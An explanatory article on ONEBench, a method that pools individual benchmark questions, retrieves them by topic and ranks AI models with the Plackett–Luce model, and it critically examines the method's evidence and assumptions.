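# ONEBench: pooling test questions from many benchmarks and ranking AI models on them

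## A shared pool of test questions, and how a custom benchmark is drawn from it

ONEBench, short for "Open-Ended Benchmarking", is a method for testing and ranking AI models. It splits existing tests into single questions and pools them in one collection that others can add to. A user names a topic, the system finds the relevant questions, and the user gets a ranking of models on those questions alone. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, which they posted in December 2024 and presented in Vienna in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Five of the six researchers work at the Tübingen AI Center in Germany. The research network ELLIS also lists the six under the title *Democratizing Evaluation with Infinity-Benchmarks*, apparently an earlier name for the same work.

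A benchmark is one or more sets of test questions with a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Exact match gives a point when the answer is identical to a reference answer, while BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores, often averaged over several benchmarks. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, is a typical benchmark and makes up a good part of the ONEBench collection.

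### The trouble with fixed test sets

People use large language models for whatever the models turn out to be good at, and test makers can't foresee every use. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a biochemist who wants a model to help design experiments with antibodies. An existing benchmark probably includes questions on antibodies, but its makers chose the mix of questions, and the scientist sees only an overall score that the antibody questions barely affect.

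Fixed benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper from Johns Hopkins University and five other institutions, gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models produce toxic text. By 2023 it could not distinguish several versions of GPT, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024. The paper also found that, in a set of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU designed to be harder, a large share were already very easy for 72 models from after June 2024.

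Another problem is contamination, in which test questions leak into the text developers use to train models, so a high score may reflect memorization. ONEBench argues that a pool helps because users can remove individual contaminated questions and because a growing collection is harder to train for than a fixed one.

That is only partly convincing. The pool's questions come from public benchmarks, so any model trained on MMLU questions has also been trained on the MMLU questions in ONEBench. The position paper also warns that large collections assembled from older benchmarks make it harder to trace where a question came from, although ONEBench does record each question's source. Organisers of a discussion session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, instead favour keeping test questions private and replacing them continually. Pooling doesn't solve saturation by itself either, because easy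 questions stay easy in a larger collection, and the pool stays useful only if somebody keeps adding difficult ones. The clear gain is in coverage, since users can recombine questions in ways that the original makers never thought of.

### What the pool holds

The basic unit is the sample, a single test item with its reference answer. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a question about the dominant strain of flu in 2010, with "H1N1/09" as the answer. A sample can also have metadata, such as its source benchmark, its task type (e.g. multiple-choice question answering) and keywords like "virology" or "history".

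ONEBench keeps its samples and models in separate tables. A relational database links the two and holds the sample-level rankings. Each of these rankings orders the models tested on one sample by how well they did on it, with ties allowed. If three models answered the flu question and only the first got it right, that model ranks above the other two, which tie. Each entry has a label for its original metric, so a user can still find, for example, all the results that began as BLEU scores.

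The pool grows through three insert operations, which add a sample, a model, or a sample-level ranking. Suppose a hospital writes 200 new questions on vaccine schedules and tries four models on them. It adds 200 rows to the sample table, adds any of the four models that the model table lacks, and then enters a short ranking for each question. It doesn't have to run every other model in the pool on the new questions. This makes it practical to expand the pool, but it also means that different models have been tested on different samples, which the designers call incompleteness.

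Ghosh and colleagues built two prototypes. ONEBench-LLM, for language models, has fewer than 100,000 samples from three sources: HELM, the Open LLM Leaderboard and Chatbot Arena. HELM is a broad evaluation project that covers both proprietary and open models, and the prototype includes all 79 models it covered at the time. The Open LLM Leaderboard tested openly available models under identical conditions. It listed a great many poorly documented models, so Ghosh and colleagues took the 100 most downloaded. Chatbot Arena collected votes from users who compared two models' answers to a prompt of their own.

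Most of ONEBench-LLM comes from a few sources. By the dataset sizes listed in the paper, about 51,000 of its 86,000 samples are Chatbot Arena comparisons, which each involve only two models. The remaining 35,000 or so are ordinary questions, including 13,800 from MMLU and 10,000 from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Dedicated datasets for law, medicine and translation supply about 1,000 questions each.

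ONEBench-LMM, for models that take images as well as text, has more samples and fewer models. It draws on VHELM, the vision counterpart of HELM, with 25 models, and on LMMs-Eval, a test suite for mostly open models, with 14. Human votes come from an arena where users chat with models about pictures, and further comparisons come from Prometheus 2, a language model used as a judge. Ghosh and colleagues report a total of under a million samples. Their list includes about 540,000 ordinary scored questions, close to 40% of them from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs. It also includes 610,000 comparisons by Prometheus 2, which would bring the total above a million if each counted as a sample.

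All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The oldest is GPT-2, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o is first in the combined image ranking. The published rankings are now too outdated to help someone choose a model, but they still show how the method behaves.

### From a query to a ranking

Suppose the scientist in the biochemistry lab types "immunology". This is a capability query, a description of the topic or task on which the user wants models ranked. An embedding model, which is a small neural network, turns the query into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares this list with those of the samples in the pool by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It takes the closest samples and discards any with a similarity below 0.3 for text or 0.7 for images. These thresholds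 can't be compared to tell which search is stricter, because the text and image prototypes use different embedding models with different scales.

The user can then apply a metadata filter to restrict the test to multiple-choice questions, or to one image type where the source benchmark recorded it. The pool has labels for the few tasks but relies on the search for topics, because nobody could list in advance every topic a user might name. Finally, the system collects the sample-level rankings for the remaining samples and combines them into one ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, a probability model of rankings.

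A custom benchmark depends on the search finding the right samples. To test the search, Ghosh and colleagues ran 40 queries on the text pool and 50 on the image pool, from "thermodynamics" to "woman holding an umbrella", and had annotators mark which results were about the topic. The annotators agreed well with one another. The search was scored by average precision, which is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top. At each relevant result, one calculates the share of results up to and including it that are relevant, then averages those shares. If the first and third of three results are relevant, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83.

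Averaged over all queries, the figure was 0.85 for text and 0.73 for images. The top result was relevant for 95% of the text queries and 94% of the image queries. Scores for individual queries varied widely. "Makeup" scored 1.00 on text but 0.22 on images, "vaccines" scored 0.86 and 0.34, and "neuroscience" scored 0.98 and 0.29. "Food chain" did better on images, with 1.00 compared to 0.54 on text. No text query scored below 0.5, but 11 of the 50 image queries did. A user who asks the image pool about vaccines will get a ranking based largely on pictures of something else, and won't be able to tell this from the ranking itself.

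Another limit of precision is that it covers only the samples the search returned, not the relevant ones it missed. To count those, somebody would have to label every sample in the pool, or in a fair random part of it, for every topic. The omission matters because the misses are unlikely to be random. A search by similarity of meaning will do best on questions that name their subject outright. For example, a case history of a feverish patient may require more immunology than a textbook definition does, yet be less similar to the word "immunology".

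A sample can also be on topic and still measure something else. The 2026 position paper gives an example from bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning puzzles that is not part of ONEBench. In one bAbI task, models must deduce which animal a character fears. When the team grouped 1,000 of these puzzles by which models solved them, the groups lined up with the correct answers, with "wolf" puzzles in one group and "sheep" puzzles in another. The puzzles were meant to measure deduction, but they partly measured the models' leanings towards certain animals. A query for "deductive reasoning" would still return them, and they would count as correct matches.

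### Whether the topic changes the ranking

A custom test is useful only if the ranking of models varies by topic. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compared the rankings for their 40 text topics with the global ranking, which is computed from the whole pool. They used Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree.

Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. For example, five models form 10 pairs. If two rankings of them differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models, 9 pairs agree and 1 disagrees, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. If there are no ties, a tau of *t* means that a fraction (1 − *t*)/2 of the pairs are in opposite order.

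A ranking from a small test will differ from the global one by chance alone, so Ghosh and colleagues also drew five random samples of the same size from the full pool. The table gives the average tau with the global ranking and, in brackets, the implied share of model pairs ranked in opposite order.

| Samples drawn | At random | By topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 (11%) | 0.68 (16%) |
| 1,000 | 0.93 (3.5%) | 0.83 (8.5%) |
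| 10,000 | 0.98 (1%) | 0.91 (4.5%) |

Topic rankings differ more from the global ranking at every size. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models specialise and that people should test them by domain.

In the 100-sample row, most of the distance between a topic ranking and the global one could be noise, since a random draw of that size already reverses 11% of the pairs. The usual error bars for benchmark scores rest on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of many observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars are inadequate for small, specialised benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The 10,000-sample row has a different problem. Ten thousand samples are more than a tenth of the text pool, and the 40 topics include "perfume" and "coffee maker". The pool cannot contain 10,000 questions about perfume, so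 many of the samples in that row must be loosely related to their topic at best, which would pull the topic rankings back towards the global one.

The 1,000-sample row is the most informative, and its gap of 0.10 is too large to be due to chance. The two sets of samples behind that gap differ in question format, metric and which models were tested, as well as in topic. A random draw reflects the whole pool, so more than half of it consists of Chatbot Arena comparisons, while a query for "law" draws mostly on LegalBench and the legal parts of MMLU. HELM and the leaderboard share only two datasets, MMLU and the arithmetic test GSM8K, so a query that draws on MedQA, a medical exam from HELM, gets no information there about models that only the leaderboard tested. A model that is good at multiple-choice questions and poor at open conversation would rank higher on the "law" sample than on a random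 one, even if it had no more legal knowledge than the other models.

Work on overlapping data gives some reason to suspect that question format and source partly explain the differences in model rankings between topics. *Metabench*, which aimed to shrink existing benchmarks, used the results of more than 5,000 language models on six tests, all of which are also in ONEBench-LLM. Scores within and between the six tests were so highly correlated that the researchers inferred a small set of common abilities, and they cut 28,632 questions to less than 3%. If a few general abilities explain most of the results, a model is unlikely to be outstanding at botany and mediocre at everything else.

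Models may still specialise, but by something other than subject. In the position paper's study of MMLU-Pro, the researchers looked for the dimensions that best explain why models succeed on different questions. The four they found looked like kinds of thinking: multi-step calculation, recall, conceptual explanation and judgment about cases. Questions from the same subject, such as physics, could differ widely on all four. GPT-5 proposed names for these dimensions and the researchers revised them, and they call the result descriptive. If it holds up, though, a search by topic sorts questions by subject, and models differ comparatively little by subject.

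Ghosh and colleagues ran a further check on the image pool and found much larger shifts. The average tau between the overall ranking and the topic rankings was only 0.22 for the top five models overall and 0.12 for the top ten. Models moved by almost eight places on average, and a significance test confirmed that the differences were systematic. However, five models make only 10 pairs, so a single swap changes tau by 0.2, and leading models tend to be close together anyway. The check also did not include a random draw for comparison, which would have shown how much of the movement came from small samples, and it relied on the image search, which is less precise.

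Two further comparisons would separate the explanations. The first would replace the random draw with a matched one, which takes as many samples from each source dataset as the query did but ignores the topic. The second would split a topic's samples in half and test whether the rankings from the two halves agree with each other more than with the ranking from a matched draw. Without these comparisons, the experiment supports the claim that the choice of samples changes the ranking, but not the stronger claim that an "immunology" ranking identifies the models that are good at immunology.

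### Repeating a result when the pool changes

People keep adding samples to the pool, so someone who ranks models on "immunology" in March and again in September may get two different orders, which makes the test hard to cite. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, and add that an expanding pool can let in bias as people collect and combine the data. To make tests repeatable, they give every sample a unique identifier and make the query deterministic, so the same query on the same pool always returns the same samples. A researcher can therefore publish the list of identifiers, and anyone can rerun the test on exactly those samples.

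This answers the objection for the questions, but the ranking also depends on which models and results were in the database that day. A careful researcher would have to specify those too, most simply by citing a dated copy of the whole pool. Identifiers make a result reproducible, but they don't stop a developer from trying "immunology", "antibodies" and "immune system" in turn and publishing the results of whichever query ranks its own model first.

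The 2026 position paper, which does not cite ONEBench, also calls for researchers to keep results question by question and publish them routinely. Its team built an archive called OpenEval to show that this is practical. An earlier abstract listed 10 million responses to 155,000 items (the team's word for samples). The current version has more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

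For each result, OpenEval stores the model's response, the exact input it received, its settings and the scores, which is more than ONEBench needs for its rankings. With these records, researchers can rescore a question after correcting its reference answer, which they couldn't do with only a stored ranking. The OpenEval team calculated how strongly success on each of 567 MMLU questions correlated with success on the rest. The correlation reached 0.84 on a good question, but it was near zero or negative on a few others, where some strong models did worse than weak ones. This can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer. ONEBench also draws on MMLU and weights every sample equally, including any flawed ones.

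The team also addresses the worry that publishing all this will make contamination worse. It argues that developers can filter out test questions more easily when they know what the questions are, and suggests holding some back, delaying the release of others, or limiting access to registered researchers. It concedes that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work.

There is no sign that ONEBench's own pool has grown, though Ghosh and colleagues wrote that it could expand to include all existing benchmarks for language and image models. In January 2026, the project page for *ONEBench to Test Them All* had the abstract and a citation but did not mention new samples or models. The same was true of their page on their laboratory's site in July 2026. There is also no public evidence that anyone outside the original team has used the insert operations.

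## Turning unlike scores into votes and votes into one ranking

ONEBench has to combine results that share no scale. For one sample the pool may hold a right or wrong mark for each of 79 models, for another a BLEU score for each, and for a third only a person's preference between two answers. Averaging these would be meaningless, so Ghosh and colleagues convert each result into an ordering of models. They then apply social choice theory, the study of voting, by treating samples as voters and models as candidates, and use a statistical model to combine the votes into one ranking.

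### From a score to an order

As in the flu example, a right/wrong mark gives an order with two levels, such as A ≻ B ∼ C, where ≻ means "did better than" and ∼ means "did equally well". A text-overlap score usually gives more levels. If the BLEU scores for a translation are 0.41 for A, 0.40 for B, and 0.12 for both C and D, the ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ D. A human preference compares only two models, so it gives an order such as A ≻ B and leaves the others out.

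From here on, only the order of the scores matters, so it makes no difference whether BLEU runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Ranking doesn't correct a poor metric, though. If BLEU scores a clumsy literal translation above a good free one, the sample-level ranking also puts them in the wrong order.

### The case for dropping the size of a score

The size of a gap between two scores is hard to interpret across tasks. Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026) make this argument about optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem, in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*. If lower is better and one algorithm reaches 47.3 while another reaches 52.1, the first has won. Whether 4.8 is a large margin depends on how hard it is to improve across that part of the scale, which people seldom know. The usual remedy is to rescale each task's results to run from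 0 to 1. But that treats every step on the scale as equally hard, and if the end points come from observed results, adding an algorithm with an extreme score changes the other algorithms' rescaled scores.

Ghosh and colleagues add that scores are often badly calibrated even within one metric, so orders can work better in practice despite containing less information. They cite *When Is It Better to Compare Than to Score?*, a 2014 paper by Nihar Shah and colleagues about judgments collected from people. People may well find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a number. ONEBench, however, derives its orders from existing scores by discarding part of the information in them, so any noise in the scores carries over into the order.

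They also point to work on image classifiers. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracies fell, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt (2024) trained and tested models on a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but very different in content, and the models again ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. These results are a good reason to trust a final ranking more than a final score. Their support for discarding score sizes at the start is weaker, because both studies ranked models by accuracy over thousands of images, and the order of models on a single image is far less stable.

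Turning scores into votes mostly discards the margin of victory. In the translation example, A's lead of 0.01 over B counts as much as B's lead of 0.28 over C. evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, a software tutorial, shows how this can change the winner. One model is nearly perfect on two datasets and scores about 0.50 on five others, while a second scores about 0.08 on the first two and 0.72 on the rest. The first has the higher mean, 0.633 to 0.539, but loses on five of the seven datasets. Someone who needed one model for all seven tasks could still reasonably prefer the first, because the second fails almost completely on two of them.

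Wurth and colleagues accept that the sizes of score differences help where a scale is meaningful and comparable across tasks, but regard this as the exception in their field. Keeping or discarding these sizes makes little difference in ONEBench's text pool. By the listed dataset sizes, only about 3,000 of its 35,000 ordinary questions have graded scores. The rest are marked right or wrong, and a two-level order preserves every difference between models that those marks show. Discarding sizes could matter more in the image pool, where over a third of the 540,000 or so scored questions use either ROUGE, an overlap score for summaries and captions, or ANLS, which gives partial credit for answers that are a few letters off.

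In both pools, the ranking also doesn't show how well a model did in absolute terms. The biochemist who types "immunology" learns which model came first, but not whether it answered 90% of the questions correctly or 40%.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model gives each competitor one positive number, its strength, and treats a ranking as a series of choices. The first place goes to one of the competitors with probability proportional to strength. The second place goes to one of those remaining by the same rule, and so on down. If w₁ is the strength of whichever model came first, w₂ that of the next, and so on, the probability of the whole ranking of m models is

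P = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₘ) × … × wₘ₋₁/(wₘ₋₁ + wₘ)

Take three models A, B and C with strengths 4, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 4/7. B then beats C to second place with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%. The same calculation gives all six orders:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8/21 (38%) |
| A, C, B | 4/21 (19%) |
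| B, A, C | 8/35 (23%) |
| B, C, A | 2/35 (6%) |
| C, A, B | 2/21 (10%) |
| C, B, A | 1/21 (5%) |

A is ahead of B in three of these orders, and the probabilities of those orders add up to 2/3. This equals A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths, 4/(4 + 2), so it doesn't depend on C's strength. This formula for two competitors is the Bradley–Terry model.

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same probabilities result from giving each item a random score centred on the logarithm of its strength, then sorting the items by score. The random part follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. In ONEBench, it represents everything that makes a model do better or worse on one question than its strength would suggest. A hard question lowers every model's score by the same amount, so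 it doesn't change their order. Ghosh and colleagues chose Plackett–Luce because models of this general kind are very hard to fit, and they describe it as the only known exception.

The random parts have to be independent across models, which is doubtful for language models. Many models in the pool are variants of one another, so they are likely to fail on the same questions. The list of 100 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard includes Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice, once from Meta and once uploaded by the group NousResearch. If the files are identical, the two should tie on every sample, but under the Plackett–Luce model each would beat the other half the time. Any model that beat one would also get credit for beating the other.

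The model also assumes that each system has a single strength across every sample in the query. A system that is excellent at genetics and poor at anatomy gets one intermediate strength for "biology", and only a narrower query can show the difference.

### Fitting the strengths

ONEBench estimates the models' unknown strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that would make the observed rankings most probable. It treats the samples as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities of their rankings together and maximises the logarithm of the product.

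Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and A beats B on 30 of 40 samples. If A wins each comparison with probability p, the probability of this record is proportional to p³⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰, which is largest at p = 0.75. A's strength is therefore three times B's.

With many models, a program has to calculate the strengths in steps. scorio, an open-source Python package for ranking models, starts with each model's share of all wins and repeatedly updates these strengths. For each opponent, it divides the number of comparisons between the two models by the sum of their current strengths. It then adds up the results and divides the model's wins by that total. If A and B both start at 0.5, A's 30 wins in 40 comparisons give it a new strength of 30/(40/1) = 0.75, and B gets 0.25. This is already the solution, but with more models the program repeats the update until the strengths stop changing.

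The probabilities depend only on the ratios between strengths. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, because the factor of ten cancels in every fraction. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying all strengths by ten adds the same constant to each score. ONEBench fixes this constant by setting the score of a baseline model, for instance one that guesses at random, to zero. If C were the baseline, the scores of A, B and C would be 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The formula in *ONEBench to Test Them All* uses plain strengths, where zero would mean a model that never wins, so the baseline's zero must refer to the logarithm.

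A model that never loses would get infinite strength, which is one reason fitting needs wins and losses that connect all the models.

### Splitting rankings into pairs

The Plackett–Luce formula doesn't allow for ties, but a sample scored right or wrong produces almost nothing but ties. One solution is to extend the formula, as PlackettLuce, a package for the statistics language R, does by adding parameters for how common ties are. In one of its examples, people compared six brands of chocolate pudding two at a time, and the fitted value implies that two equally good brands would tie about 27% of the time. For large groups, the extended formula takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every set of models that might have tied, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 models out of 100. A version in scorio uses a recursive formula to avoid listing every set.

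Rank breaking is simpler. It splits each ranking into pairwise comparisons and fits the statistical model to those. On a right/wrong sample, every model that was right beats every model that was wrong. If c of m models were right, keeping all of these pairs gives c × (m − c) comparisons. With 100 models, a sample yields 2,500 comparisons when half of them are right and 99 when only one is. A sample that every model answers correctly yields none. Samples of medium difficulty therefore supply most of the comparisons.

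Plain accuracy has much the same property, since a question that separates few models has little effect on their order. If c of m models answer a question correctly, each of them wins m − c comparisons and each of the other models loses c. A right answer therefore always gives a model m more net wins than a wrong one, however hard the question. If every model has answered every question, ordering the models by wins minus losses gives the same ranking as accuracy. A Bradley–Terry fit can give a different order because it also takes the strength of each opponent into account.

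The number of models tested matters more. A right answer earns 100 more net wins than a wrong one on a sample that 100 models have tried, but only four more on a sample that four models have tried. A Chatbot Arena vote yields only one comparison, so if ONEBench kept every pair, all 51,000 Arena votes in the text pool would supply about as many comparisons as 20 questions that half of 100 models got right. Each vote would still count in full between its two models, but the scored questions would determine nearly all of the overall ranking. Samples with graded metrics would also count for more than right/wrong questions. With all 79 HELM models and no ties, ranking by BLEU score yields 3,081 comparisons, while a right/wrong question yields at most 1,560. Samples would therefore have very unequal influence, even though ONEBench doesn't explicitly weight them.

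The 2,500 comparisons all come from 100 answers to one question, so they are not 2,500 independent observations. Wurth and colleagues therefore object to treating the pairs from one ranking as independent, and they fit Plackett–Luce to full rankings instead. The strengths estimated from pairs can still be sensible, but error bars that treat every pair as independent will be much too narrow. It is safer to compute them by resampling whole questions and refitting.

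How far all this applies to ONEBench depends on which pairs it keeps. Ghosh and colleagues describe their procedure as partial rank breaking, but they don't specify in the paper which pairs that includes or what happens to ties. scorio, which is unconnected to ONEBench, has functions that handle pairs and ties in different ways. Its basic Plackett–Luce function drops ties, counts every decisive pair and fits the Bradley–Terry formula. Another compares each model that was right with the entire group that was wrong, so a sample that c of m models got right gives c choices instead of c × (m − c) pairs. A third treats all the models that were right as a single tied choice, so each sample counts once.

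### The rival methods

Ghosh and colleagues compare their method with four others. One is Elo, which comes from chess and updates both players' ratings after every match. The expected result for A is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. A's rating then changes by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and the expected result. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, the factor is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings go to 1,016 and 984. B then earns 17.5 points for beating a higher-rated opponent, so B finishes ahead, 1,001.5 to 998.5. If B had won first, A would finish ahead. Giving later results more weight makes some sense for chess players, whose form changes, but the samples in a pool have no natural order.

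The LMArena method, named after the company that runs Chatbot Arena, avoids this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all comparisons at once. The company has released the code behind its leaderboard as *Arena-Rank*, an open-source Python package.

Borda and Dowdall are voting rules that give points by place. With m models, Borda gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second and so on down to 0. Dowdall gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which favours first places. Suppose two samples rank three models A, B, C, a third ranks them B, C, A and a fourth ranks them C, B, A. Borda puts B first with 5 points, ahead of A with 4 and C with 3. Dowdall puts A first with 2.67 points, ahead of B with 2.5 and C with 2.17. Borda points also depend on how many models are ranked, as Wurth and colleagues note. First place among four models earns 3 points, while fiftieth place among 100 earns 50. This is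 awkward for a pool whose samples rank different numbers of models.

On the same four samples, Plackett–Luce ranks B first. Fitted to the full rankings and scaled to add up to 1, the strengths are 0.27 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.23 for C. Splitting the rankings into their 12 pairs first turns this into a Bradley–Terry fit, with strengths of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23. The order is the same here, but the two procedures use the data differently.

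Ghosh and colleagues write that, unlike Chatbot Arena, they use "the pairwise variant of the Plackett-Luce model", and they report better results than the LMArena method. But with two competitors, Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry are the same formula, so the probability model can't explain the better results, which must come from how each program fits the strengths, treats ties or selects the data.

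The way a program handles ties can reverse a ranking. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Only A is right on 6, only B is right on 2, and they tie on the other 92. On another 100 questions, C beats B 60 times and loses 40 times. A program that drops ties rates A three times as strong as B and C only 1.5 times as strong as B, so A ranks above C. A program that counts each tie as half a win for both models gives A 52 wins to B's 48, a ratio of 1.08, so C ranks above A.

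## Whether the combined ranking is the right one

The methods in the previous section produce different rankings from the same votes. To find out which to trust, Ghosh and colleagues ran several methods on the results behind four leaderboards and compared each ranking with the order given by the leaderboard's average scores.

### Agreement with leaderboard averages

For the comparison, ONEBench rescaled all numerical scores to between 0 and 1 and ranked the models by their average rescaled score. The table gives Kendall's tau between that ranking and each method's.

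| Leaderboard | ONEBench | LMArena method | Elo | Borda | Dowdall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VHELM | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

ONEBench comes first or ties for first in every row. Its lead over the LMArena method is small on the two text leaderboards. On HELM, ONEBench orders roughly 185 of the 3,081 model pairs differently from the average, compared to 231 for the LMArena method. The lead is larger on images. On LMMs-Eval, ONEBench orders about 16 of the 91 pairs differently, compared to about 26 for the LMArena method.

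Ghosh and colleagues attribute Elo's poor results to assumptions that don't hold for AI models. But Elo's formula for the expected result is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, with a strength of 10^(R/400) for a rating of R. The LMArena method uses the same formula and does far better, so the more likely cause is that Elo updates ratings after every match. Borda and Dowdall perform very poorly on the image leaderboards, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to their lack of a probability model. But they also describe those two leaderboards as less complete, which suggests the simpler explanation that adding up points penalises models with fewer results unless someone corrects for that.

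The whole table counts any departure from the average-score ranking as an error, even though Ghosh and colleagues want to replace the average score. A method with a tau of 1 on all four leaderboards would only reproduce the rankings people already had. Ghosh and colleagues admit that the procedure is "suboptimal" but reply that no other ground truth exists for real data.

That is a fair reply where the average is trustworthy. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, every question is marked right or wrong, so nobody has to decide how much a BLEU point is worth, and a method that strayed far from the average would be suspect. But matching the average there is an easy test, since Dowdall does it equally well. ONEBench's clearest wins are on VHELM and LMMs-Eval, where the methods differ most. The average is also hardest to defend there, because it combines right/wrong marks with rescaled overlap scores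 for captions.

A simple average depends on how much each dataset counts. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this by replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, which is equivalent to giving the task less weight. They then used an algorithm to search for the combination of replacements across tasks that would change the ranking most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it could reverse 13% of model pairs even when every task kept at least half of its true answers. ONEBench's tau of 0.99 means that its ranking disagrees with the average on about 0.5% of pairs, while the LMArena method disagrees on about 1.5%. Zhang and Hardt looked for the worst case, and they used the 100 top models, whose scores are probably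 closer together than those of the 100 most downloaded models in ONEBench. Still, if changing the weights can alter the average ranking that much, a difference of one percentage point in how well two methods match it means little.

### A simulation with a known answer

Simulated data avoid the problem, because the researcher sets the true ranking. Following a design by Pierre Colombo and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues simulated 100 systems with evenly spaced true scores. They drew 1,000 measurements, adding random noise to each system's score in each one. They kept the raw scores for a third of the measurements, recorded only whether each score passed a random threshold for another third, and recorded only which of two systems scored higher for the rest.

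They repeated this with four spacings between systems. At the narrowest, the better of two neighbouring systems wins 50.25% of the time, and the best system beats the worst only 73% of the time. ONEBench's ranking still reached a tau of 0.92 with the true ranking, against 0.88 for the LMArena method and 0.28 for Elo. At the widest spacing, the figures were 0.99, 0.93 and 0.85.

The simulation shows that the program can recover a ranking from mixed kinds of measurement. But the noise came from a Gumbel distribution, with the same spread for every system and no correlation between systems. The Plackett–Luce model is exactly right under those conditions, so the simulation tests the method only on data that fits its assumptions. A harder simulation would give the systems correlated errors or two separate skills, as real models may have, and measure how quickly tau falls.

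The probability model can't explain the lead over the LMArena method here either, since both methods use the same formula for pairs. The LMArena method got slightly worse, from 0.95 to 0.93, when the spacing doubled, which should have made the task easier. This suggests that the cause is the way its program processes the data.

### Standards from voting theory

Without a true ranking to compare against, one can still ask whether a method follows sensible rules. Ghosh and colleagues say theirs has three properties from voting theory. Anonymity means that shuffling the samples doesn't change the ranking, and neutrality means that the models' names don't affect it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the comparison between two models doesn't depend on which other models are present.

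Anonymity and neutrality are weak requirements. An ordinary average meets both, although Elo fails anonymity because the order of matches affects its ratings. Ghosh and colleagues also write that anonymity stops the system from relying too heavily on any single vote, but that doesn't follow, because a question that many models have tried can still supply far more comparisons than a Chatbot Arena vote.

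The ONEBench paper concedes that its method lacks two other properties, pairwise majority consistency and separability, and cites a proof by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020). Pairwise majority consistency requires that if most comparisons favour A over B, B over C, and A over C, the ranking is A, B, C. In the proof's example, A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2, while B beats C by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a strength of 1, B 1.37 and C 0.28, which puts B first because its large margin over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. Noothigattu and colleagues don't consider this absurd, since a strong preference can reasonably override a weak one. Among random datasets in which the majority gave three competitors a clear order, the Bradley–Terry model departed from that order in 16.6%.

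They also proved that the fit has two properties that are harder to give up. If A beats B more often than B beats A, and A also wins more and loses less than B against every other model, A can't rank below B. And an extra win for A over B never lowers A's standing relative to any model and never raises B's.

Separability requires that if A ranks above C in each of two datasets, A also ranks above C in the combined data. Noothigattu and colleagues give a case where this fails. A beats C by 6 to 4 in both datasets. In one of them C also beats B by 100 to 1, and in the other B beats A by 100 to 1. A ranks above C in each dataset, but in the combined data C beats B and B beats A by such wide margins that C ranks first.

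Ghosh and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by splitting each of their four leaderboards, and the simulated data, into random halves five times. When both halves ranked two models in the same order, the full data did too in 100% of cases. The figure was also 100% for the LMArena method, and 83% to 97% for Elo.

Random halves are an easy test, though, because they contain nearly the same mix of questions. The counterexample depends on datasets that compare different models in very different proportions. ONEBench's pool is made of such datasets, and a user might well merge a query for "immunology" with one for "virology". Splitting the pool by source or topic would have tested separability where it is most likely to fail.

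### Accuracy and the majority

When every model has been marked right or wrong on every question, ranking by accuracy always agrees with a majority vote between any two models, where each question is a vote for the model that alone got it right. Questions that both models got right add equally to their totals, so model A's lead over model B in correct answers is the number of questions only A got right minus the number only B got right, which is also A's margin in the vote.

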